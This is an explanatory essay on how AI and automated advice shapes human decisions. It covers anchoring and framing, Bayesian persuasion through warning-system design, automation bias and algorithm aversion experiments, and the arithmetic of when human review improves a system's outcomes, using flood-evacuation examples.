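An index of 0 means that the estimate equals the anchor, and 1 means that it is as far from the anchor as the truth is. The average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. If those averages carried over to a flood that would really kill 2,000 people, an official who had seen the figure 10,000 would guess about 5,900 deaths if it came at the top of the page and 4,600 if it came at the bottom. (The reported effect size, 0.52, is smaller than the roughly 0.8 that the averages and their spread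 would normally imply, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

Experts give weight to a machine's number too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Much of this may have been sensible, because the AI's estimate, unlike an irrelevant number, was real evidence, and performance improved overall.

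Describing the same outcome differently can change what people choose, an effect called framing. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same average. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When the same result was described as 400 people dying, 22% did. *CogBias* (2026) cites later reviews in which framing effects were robust and moderate in size. In Waterproef, a screen could truthfully have shown the officials either that a full evacuation would save 8,000 people or that 2,000 would die in a flood even if everyone got the order.

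Leaving out the recommendation would remove the ranking but not the other effects. All of these effects can occur without persuasive writing, although a language model that can argue for the option it recommends might add to them.

### How often does the adviser decide?

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, offer a way to put numbers on the adviser's influence. In their model, a principal holds the formal right to decide and an agent investigates the options for her. The official can stand in for the principal and the flood model for the agent. With probability $E$ the official finds out for herself how good each option is, and then she picks her favourite. With probability $e$ the adviser finds out. If the adviser knows and the official doesn't, she approves whatever the adviser proposes, so the adviser in effect decides in a share

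$$(1 - E)\,e$$

of cases. Suppose she manages to work through the evidence independently in one emergency out of five, so $E = 0.2$, and the flood model has an informed answer 95% of the time, so $e = 0.95$. The adviser then decides in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of cases and the official in 20%. In the remaining 4% neither knows enough, and nothing happens.

The formula assumes that each side learns everything or nothing, that one side's success doesn't depend on the other's, and that an uninformed official follows the advice. Aghion and Tirole justify the last assumption by making at least one option very bad, so that she would rather not guess, and by giving the two sides partly shared aims. The model doesn't fit well when an official half understands the evidence and would catch only a gross error. Even an uninformed official may have some power left. If she can verify the adviser's evidence, she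 can refuse to approve a plan until the adviser has ruled out the disastrous one.

The 76% is also not a rate of bad decisions. In a simple version of the model, the adviser's favourite option is the official's favourite too with probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.9$, only 7.6% of cases end with an option that she wouldn't have chosen. The adviser raises her chance of getting her favourite from 20% to 88%. On these numbers, it is rational for her to approve plans that she hasn't checked.

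But $E$ isn't fixed, because the official also chooses how much effort to put into checking. Her gain from becoming informed is proportional to $1 - \alpha e$, the chance that she wouldn't otherwise get her favourite option. With $\alpha = 0.9$, this chance is 0.55 if the adviser is informed half the time and 0.145 if it is informed 95% of the time. Improving the flood model this much therefore cuts her gain from checking it by almost three-quarters, so she will probably check less. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also shift real authority to the adviser. An evacuation involves a lot of both, especially if one official is responsible for ten districts.

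Aghion and Tirole's agent is a person with his own career and preferences. A flood model has neither, but the interests of the company that sells it or the ministry that commissions it can differ from the official's. For software, $\alpha$ measures how well the objective the builders gave the model matches what the official wants.

### A warning that is right half the time

The official in that model gives way because she doesn't know enough. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an adviser can steer even someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the adviser gathers evidence. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The same numbers can be used in an example about floods.

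Suppose 30% of storm days bring a flood, and the official evacuates whenever she thinks a flood is at least 50% likely. She never evacuates if she has no further information, and she evacuates on 30% of storm days if she has a perfect warning system. Now suppose the system's builder wants as many evacuations as possible and designs it to warn on every flood day and on three in seven dry storm days.

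Out of 100 storm days, 30 bring floods, and all of them get a warning. The other 70 are dry, and three-sevenths of those, another 30, get one too. So there are 60 warnings, and half are correct:

$$P(\text{flood} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

That is just enough for the official, who evacuates on 60% of days although she knows that only 30% bring a flood.

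The builder can get her to evacuate on at most 60 days in 100, because floods occur on 30 of them and she evacuates only when at least half of the days with the same signal have floods. A system that warned on every flood day and half of the dry days would issue 65 warnings, but 46% would be correct, so she would ignore them all.

The official gains nothing from this system. If she had no warnings and always stayed, she would be right on the 70 dry days. With the warnings, she is right on the 30 flood days and the 40 dry days without a warning, which is also 70. She counts a needless evacuation and a missed flood as equally bad, as her 50% threshold implies. Perfect warnings would have made her right every time. She isn't deceived, and the warnings do contain information, but the builder has designed the system so that only the builder benefits.

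Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the official evacuates when the probability is exactly 50%. The result hardly depends on this assumption, because a builder who warned on 40% of dry days would still get her to evacuate on 58% of days, with a probability just above her threshold. The result depends much more on the builder knowing the threshold. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates the judge's loss aversion. Likewise, an official who needed 60% certainty would never act on the warnings described above.

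The model also requires the adviser to commit to a way of gathering evidence and to report the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when that commitment is only partly credible. Software may fit this assumption better than people do, since a fixed program applies the same rule to every storm. But it is a poor fit for the assumption that the official knows the rule. If she believes that 90% of the warnings are correct, the 60% limit no longer applies, at least until she has seen enough dry days to learn otherwise. She may then start to distrust every warning. Qin cites experimental evidence that stating the uncertainty preserves trust better than reducing the number of false alarms does. A "50% chance of flooding" would therefore be more honest than a bare warning, and quite possibly keep her trust for longer.

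### Slant without intent

A warning system can lead to more evacuations even if nobody intends it to. Its developers might reasonably train it to treat a missed flood as four times as bad as a false alarm. It will then issue a warning whenever $4p > 1 - p$, where $p$ is its estimated probability of a flood, which means whenever $p$ is above 20%. An official who weighs the two errors equally would not evacuate if she saw a 30% forecast, but she sees only the warning. The developers may never have thought of the factor of four as a decision about evacuation.

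Data can also slant the result, in either direction. At Grand Forks, the forecasters used a rating curve to convert the river's flow into a height. The curve became inaccurate as the water approached and then passed the previous record, because the records contained little or nothing about how the river behaved at that level. The forecast height was therefore too low, though nobody intended it, and the forecasters had to raise it even though their estimate of the flow hadn't changed.

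Language models can introduce a slant when they summarise. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews, and used another model to classify the tone of each text and its summary. The tone changed in about 22% of cases. In the news interviews, most changes were from negative to neutral or the reverse. About 6% of the summaries leaned noticeably towards the beginning of the text. The models were small or old, and the researchers assumed, but did not test, that such changes would affect readers. Still, if an engineer's report describes the weak section of a dike on its last page, a summary that favours the opening may omit or underplay it.

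### Human advisers have this power too

This kind of influence existed before AI. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people. They note that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions, and that shareholders have limited control over the boards they elect. Their approach comes from Max Weber's account of how administrative staff can exert substantial control over a bureaucracy. The Treasury also needed no software to describe the circuit breaker's effects as "catastrophic" in a paper for the Chancellor without giving him anything to compare them with.

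People may respond similarly to human and AI advisers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which advice changed people's beliefs in similar ways whether it was labelled as human or AI. Influence over the options is not enough to make a decision illegitimate, because advisers routinely shape the options for ministers whose decisions we accept as legitimate.

The reply is right that influence by itself isn't a reason to object to AI advice. But a civil servant who frames a choice badly usually does so for one minister or one city, whereas a vendor can sell the same flood software to fifty cities. Suppose fifty districts each have their own adviser, who misses one flood in ten. If the advisers' errors are independent, about five districts will be unprepared for a flood that threatens them all. If all fifty use the same software, with the same error rate, they may all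 be prepared for nine floods and unprepared for the tenth. The average number of errors is the same, but in the tenth flood no district has buses or shelters ready to lend to its neighbours. Bader has a similar worry about companies whose teams all start from the same machine-written synthesis.

Uniformity also has advantages. Districts with the same risk get the same advice, and one update can correct the mistake in every district if somebody finds it. Fifty human advisers may also overlook the same things if they trained at the same university.

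An official can also question a human adviser. She can ask what he left out, which assumption worries him most, and whether he'd move his own family tonight. He might notice from her questions that she has mistaken 49 feet for a maximum. A dashboard doesn't allow such questioning, though a language model does to some extent. In Okumura's experiment, a one-sentence request to reconsider brought back most of the missing causal caveats, but the person had to know what to ask. An official could also consult a second AI system, a situation that *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) analyses, but this will catch few errors if both systems tend to make the same ones.

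Software is easier to test than a human adviser. A city with access to the warning system could run it on a thousand past storms, count the warnings on dry days and find the three in seven. It could also adjust the weight on missed floods and see which recommendations change. A civil servant can't advise on the same thousand storms twice, and his first answers would influence his second if he tried. To run these tests, the city would need the vendor's permission, good records of the storms that caused no flood, and somebody with the time to do the work.

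## Why do people accept wrong advice and miss what a system leaves out?

A city that can't test its flood software on a thousand past storms has to rely on an official to notice when the output is wrong. In experiments going back to the early 1990s, mostly with pilots, students and doctors, people often didn't notice errors, or noticed them and followed the output anyway. This tendency, called automation bias, leads people to accept wrong advice and to miss what the system leaves out.

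People make an error of commission when they act on a system's wrong output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. Three-quarters did so, compared with a quarter of pilots who used a paper checklist. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not report it. For example, a pilot using autopilot may not notice the aircraft drifting off its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

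Jovchevski and colleagues count such errors as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that the system was wrong. An official who follows a bad forecast when no other information is available has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

### A computer that failed 12 times in 100

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, half in each group. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

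Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for needles entering the red. Eight short flights included 100 waypoint and gauge events. The computer gave the right prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six, and an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map for the other six. The researchers had told the students that the instruments, unlike the computer, were always accurate.

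| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary events handled correctly, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the computer was silent, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| All events handled correctly, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without a computer hardly ever missed the six unannounced events, so the events can't have been hard to see. Among the students with a computer, all but one followed at least one of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

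The paper's abstract says that the students without the computer outperformed those who had it. That is true of the 12 events on which the computer failed. Over all 100 events the students with the computer did better, because they gained about 11 ordinary events and lost about 6 of the others. This works out at a gain of 0.127 for each event the computer got right and a loss of 0.516 for each one it got wrong. If $f$ is the share of events on which it fails, the gain and the loss cancel out when

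$$0.127\,(1 - f) = 0.516\,f, \qquad f \approx 0.20$$

So if the students had behaved the same way at any failure rate, the computer would have stopped being worth having once it failed on about one event in five, though they would probably have become warier before that. The count also gives every event equal weight, although a missed engine fire matters much more than a missed waypoint.

Professional pilots also accept wrong advice, so the problem isn't limited to students working for course credit, who may not care much about a simulated aeroplane. Aviation Today describes pilots on simulated flights who received a false message that an engine was on fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose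 a fire, so they knew the right rule but hadn't applied it.

### Did they fail to look, or look and not believe?

People may rely on the computer to save effort, since checking a gauge takes attention and the computer is usually right. They may also trust it too much, so that they check the gauge, see that its reading contradicts the computer, and believe the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these two explanations by removing the need to check the gauge.

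A researcher asked 70 students to imagine a damaged aircraft whose computer recommended shutting down engine 1 while the gauges pointed to engine 2. She told them how often each source was right, varied those figures, and scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, and the students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. In similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor, the averages were −0.01 and 0.04. People showed no overall preference for the computer when they had both pieces of information in front of them, which suggests that the students in the earlier flying task hadn't looked at both.

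This is good evidence, although people in a cockpit don't get each instrument's reliability as a percentage, with time to compare them. People also leaned towards acting in scenarios where one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing, such as those with the car and the reactor. In the flying task, the computer's wrong instructions generally called for action when the gauges implied that people should do nothing, so this preference may account for some of the 65%.

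More recent work shows that people sometimes defer to advice even after examining the evidence themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others in which participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Some then received advice. Among participants who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% of those without advice cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received AI-labeled advice to cooperate. Advice labeled as a human expert's had no significant effect. The participants had already weighed the evidence, so a failure to examine it can't explain the difference.

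Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people fail to check the system, and strong automation bias when they consider contrary evidence but follow the system anyway. Their main example of the strong kind is a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice.

Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong AI advice had reversed an expert's correct judgement in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In these cases, the expert's unaided estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was wrong too. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the share that direct DNA sequencing requires, as the true figure. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the AI's advice turned a wrong judgement into a right one in 29 other cases.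 These switches therefore did slightly more harm than good, although the AI helped overall.

The 7% probably understates how often experts give way to wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right. If, hypothetically, the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, those five would account for 140 estimates, and the 38 reversals would be 27% of them.

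But the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. At least two weeks passed between the two rounds, and an expert who answers 27% in the first may well answer 23% in the second without any help. The experiment didn't include a second unaided round, which would have shown how often that happens.

An expert who is unsure and knows that the system is usually right may do best to follow it, even though its advice will sometimes be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that how confident someone feels doesn't determine how much trust the system deserves. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a credit model's training data contained too few gig workers, and defers to the model about a gig worker anyway. He does seem biased, but only because he knows about the model's weakness. Unless the pathologists had a similar warning about particular images, some of their reversals may have been reasonable,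 even though they turned out to be wrong.

Misplaced trust and saved effort can each explain why people follow wrong advice, depending on how easy it is to see contrary information. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's earlier work, when this information was easy to see, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice. When people had to look for the information, vigilance and effort mattered more. For example, an official with a river gauge on the same screen as the forecast mainly needs to trust the gauge, but if she has to phone for the reading, she must first decide to make the call.

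### Busy people and shared jobs

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey linked automation bias to attention as well as trust. Someone with several tasks looks less often at whatever the automation seems to be handling. This fits the flying task, where the joystick needed constant attention. However, any attention the students with the computer saved on the gauges didn't visibly improve their tracking with the joystick, which was no better than that of the students without it.

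Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also appears when people have only one task. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in people reading heart traces and looking for cancer on scans. Lyell and others had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs with software that sometimes gave wrong advice. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no software. The researchers attributed this partly to the students looking up less of the information that could have revealed the mistake.

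The remaining explanation is diffused responsibility. People put in less effort when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as another person sharing it. In the flying experiment, students who said that the computer let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of what it left out. They answered after the flights, though, so some may have been explaining their errors to themselves.

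Skitka then tested whether a second person would help and found that pairs did no better than people working alone. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people watched independently and each missed 31%, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events.

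Sharing responsibility may have made each person try less hard, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they may have been too busy. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and it would be just as hard to tell them apart in a control room where a second official is also answering the phones.

### When disagreeing takes work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of the effort explanation. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions but attributed them to an AI. Workers in one condition only had to click to reject a suggestion, while those in the other also had to type in the right number.

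The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes extra effort. The workers who had to type did make fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer right ones. The extra work made people more accepting in general, but it did not make them less accurate on this task. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

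Bengio and colleagues also mention that workers with a favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer errors. Beck and colleagues had attitude scores only for the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey the week before. Among them, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

The trial favoured sceptics, so it doesn't show that they make better reviewers in general. Only the last seven tables counted towards the score, and four of their seven suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion unread would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all. With a system that is right 95% of the time, rejecting everything would score 5%, and the sceptics' habit of rejecting correct suggestions would lower their scores much more. The trial also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors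 the suggestions caused.

### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a system's advice even where it is better than their own judgement. In the best-known demonstration, a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that Beck and colleagues cite, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it outperformed human judgement overall.

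Suppose an official makes the right call in 70 storms out of 100 and her software makes it in 85. If she stops using the software after it misses a flood, she gives up 15 correct calls in every 100 storms. One miss should hardly change her mind, since a system that is right 85% of the time is wrong about one time in seven. A miss should matter more if it reveals a recurring fault, like the gap in the river records at Grand Forks, but someone who sees only the error usually can't tell whether it came from such a fault.

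Researchers who study advice measure how far people move towards it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the official first expects 2,000 deaths, an adviser says 6,000 and she settles on 3,200, she has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues report that this is about the average in earlier research, while about 0.5 would be rational for sound advice that is independent of one's own estimate. So people tend to give advice too little weight, whoever it comes from. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system gave its advice a weight of 0.54. That figure comes from a separate study, so it doesn't prove that people give software's advice more weight than a colleague's, but the Klingbeil experiment also suggests that they do.

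People tend to expect a lot from automation at first. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and others, most participants predicted that an automated aid would do much better than a human aid. Trust can fall once people see errors, but it doesn't always fall by the right amount. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, even though they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did.

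Knowledge of AI seems to affect which mistake people make. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore move some officials from aversion to over-reliance. The study can't confirm this, because the researchers measured people's knowledge and didn't assign it at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

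### How one person can do both

People become averse to a system after they see it make an error. If a flood is forecast for tomorrow and doesn't come, everyone in the city knows the forecast was wrong. Errors about missing plans and rejected options mostly stay hidden, so an official could easily lose faith in the daily forecast and keep trusting the scenario model, even though the forecast is probably more reliable.

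People also rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, according to 1992 work by Lee and Moray that Rosbach and colleagues cite. An official who grew up in the district may overrule the software about which roads flood first, then accept its estimate of hospital capacity without question. She under-relies on the software if she overrates her knowledge of the roads, and over-relies on it if she accepts the capacity estimate when the hospital has already sent her a different number.

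A person's general attitude to computers predicts only part of what they will do. In Skitka's aircraft scenario, the average was close to zero, but individual students still tended to lean one way or the other.

### Conditions that recur

Most researchers list workload as a cause, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, time limits didn't make reversals more frequent, but the experts who reversed their judgment under time pressure ended up further from the correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. People in a great hurry may rely on it less because deciding alone is quicker than reading the advice.

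The difficulty of checking has more consistent support as an explanation, provided that it includes the knowledge checking requires. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Typing in the correct number takes little effort by comparison. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, perhaps because money can't help people apply a rule they haven't learned, or because the bonus was only £0.75.

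Experience with a system has less predictable effects. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. In their own trial, the first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. This hardly affected how the workers treated the next seven, perhaps because three examples are too few to change anyone's mind.

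Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent these errors either. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but Jovchevski and colleagues report that wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. They also report that in one study experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experienced pilots may have learned from thousands of hours of watching an autopilot work that checking it is usually unnecessary.

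Accountability seems to help if people feel it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some airline pilots more accountable during simulated flights, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whether or not they were in that group, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may already have been more careful people.

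Whether people accept wrong advice also depends on what they can be held accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that advises American doctors on prescribing. A doctor who departs from its recommendations risks being seen as an overprescriber and possibly losing their licence. Such doctors have a reason to follow advice they have checked and believe is wrong, and eliminating their automation bias wouldn't remove that reason.

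## When does a human check improve the outcome?

A reviewer can leave an error in place by accepting a wrong output, or create a new one by rejecting a correct output. The value of the review depends on how often she makes each mistake and how often the system is wrong.

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to evacuate. The system errs with probability $e$, and the reviewer reverses a share $h$ of its errors and a share $f$ of its correct outputs. With only two possible answers, reversing an error always repairs it and reversing a correct output always spoils it. After review, the error rate is

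$$e(1-h) + (1-e)f$$

This is lower than $e$ only if she repairs more than she spoils:

$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e > \frac{f}{h+f}$$

Suppose she catches half of the system's errors and wrongly reverses one correct output in twenty, so $h = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$. Her review then helps only if the system is wrong more than 9.1% of the time. In 10,000 cases, she has these effects on a mediocre system and a good one:

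| System's error rate | Errors before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 1,500 | 750 | 425 | 1,175 |
| 3% | 300 | 150 | 485 | 635 |

The same reviewer cuts the first system's errors by about a fifth but more than doubles those of the second system, which has a 3% error rate. To improve the second system's results while still catching half of its errors, she could change no more than about 1.5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones.

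The condition also means that more than half of her overrides must be right. With the first system, 64% are right, and with the second, 24%. An organisation can check this without knowing $e$, $h$ or $f$ if it finds out how the overridden cases turned out.

In practice, $h$ and $f$ probably change with the system. A better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower $h$. If people trust the system more, they will reverse fewer of its outputs, both correct and incorrect.

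### When one mistake is much worse than the other

The table counts every error equally. If the errors she repairs would each do harm $L$ on average and the ones she creates do harm $K$, review reduces total harm when $e\,h\,L > (1-e)\,f\,K$. For the 3% system, the repaired errors have to be at least 3.2 times as harmful as the new ones.

That can easily happen with floods. A missed flood can kill people, while nearly everyone returns home after a needless evacuation. Suppose a needless evacuation counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed flood as 100. The reviewer's 150 repairs prevent 15 missed floods and 135 needless evacuations, or 15 × 100 + 135 = 1,635 units of harm. The 485 errors she creates add 5 missed floods and 480 needless evacuations, or 5 × 100 + 480 = 980 units. Her review is therefore worth having, even though it more than doubles the number of errors.

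But if 12 of her 485 new errors had been missed floods, she would have caused 1,673 units of harm and the conclusion would reverse again. The conclusion depends on seven cases in 10,000, and few cities will have records good enough to count them.

She would do better still if she could order an evacuation that the system advised against but couldn't cancel one that it recommended. She would then prevent the same 15 missed floods, cause none, and add 480 needless evacuations, for a net benefit of 1,020 units instead of 655. (This ignores the trust that residents would lose after so many false alarms.)

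### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

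Differences are reported as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A value of −0.23 means the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower.

| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
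| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, outperformed the two together. In decision tasks people choose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Creation tasks showed a gain, but it is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

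Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered most. One team in the collection tested different tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. Per 100 reviews, the AI alone made 27 errors and people using it made 31, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. They made 10 errors per 100 pictures when using the AI, so they corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors.

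Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This seems right for the hotel reviews. Someone who is right 55% of the time, when random guessing would be right 50% of the time, has very little basis for overruling an AI.

Results varied widely around the average, and most experiments scored overall accuracy, so a missed flood would count the same as a needless evacuation. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that in radiology or bail decisions it may be worth including a person even if the AI is more accurate on average, if that person reduces the rare and very serious errors. They also warn that the tasks researchers chose may not represent how AI is used outside the laboratory. Courts and companies have their own records of overrides.

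The studies also end in June 2023, before most research on generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2022–23 experiments alone show no overall effect, which is some sign that results had improved by then.

That trend doesn't continue in a newer synthesis by the same team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI again did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone ($g$ = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments).

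AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this preprint, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The preprint includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models were probably out of date by the time it appeared. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies agree, which is fairly strong evidence that people who work with a system better than themselves usually do worse than it would alone, at least in laboratory tasks.

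In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 collection had only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance. Dividing the work is promising, but the analysis was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### The case for letting the formula decide

The psychologist Paul Meehl made a similar case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the rule did at least as well. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons in 2000 and found that the statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6–16% of the studies, and they did worse relative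 to the statistical predictions when they had interviews.

One advantage of a rule is that it gives the same facts the same weight every time, while a clinician may weigh them differently after a bad night or a memorable patient.

A common argument for human checks is that people know facts outside the data, and Meehl took it seriously. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should obviously overrule the formula. Likewise, a dike warden might report water coming through a crack that no sensor covers.

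Overrides of this kind can improve even a very good system. Suppose such facts come up in 100 of the 10,000 cases, and the system with the 3% error rate is wrong in 90 of them. An official who overrides it only in those 100 cases corrects 90 errors and introduces 10, reducing the total from 300 to 220. The earlier reviewer corrected more errors, 150, but left a total of 635.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. An official who overrides because the river looks high is mostly reacting to information the system already has from the gauge. She has a much better reason to override if she can name a fact the system lacks. There may be fewer such facts than in Meehl's day, because a language model can read the warden's message, but only if someone gives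 it the message.

Meehl's evidence also comes from predictions that researchers could score against what happened. It supports leaving a well-tested flood forecast unchanged, but gives much less support for deferring to a scenario model's estimate for a policy that nobody has tried.

### Why a reviewer may never find out

An official can't apply the override condition without some idea of how good the system is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically why she may never get one. In the paper's model, a doctor repeatedly decides whether to perform a biopsy, using her own judgement and a machine's recommendation. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She finds out whether a recommendation was right only if she does the biopsy, and otherwise her belief about the machine doesn't change.

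In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer. The better kind of machine flags 90 of them and 5% of the healthy patients, while the worse kind flags 70 and 10%. The doctor has the better kind and biopsies everyone it flags, so she does 585 biopsies, of which 495 find nothing. She counts those 495 against the machine, but she doesn't credit it for the 9,405 healthy patients it correctly cleared, because she never checks them.

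The doctor's trust in the machine falls until she goes back to relying on her own judgement. She then does some biopsies that the machine advised against, discovers that it was usually right, and begins to trust it again. Once she trusts it enough to follow its advice, false alarms accumulate and her trust falls again. With these numbers, the cycle never ends if fewer than about 13% of patients have cancer.

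The opposite mistake can happen when the disease is common. If she follows a worse machine, she sees its many successes but not the cancers it missed. With the same numbers, a prevalence above about 28% may leave her permanently convinced that the worse machine is the better one.

The model is somewhat too pessimistic, because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, and a careful doctor could learn something from how often the machine flags a case. Flood forecasts mostly avoid this problem, since everyone sees whether the river rose. But an engineer deciding whether to dig into a dike to look for hidden erosion is in much the same position as the doctor.

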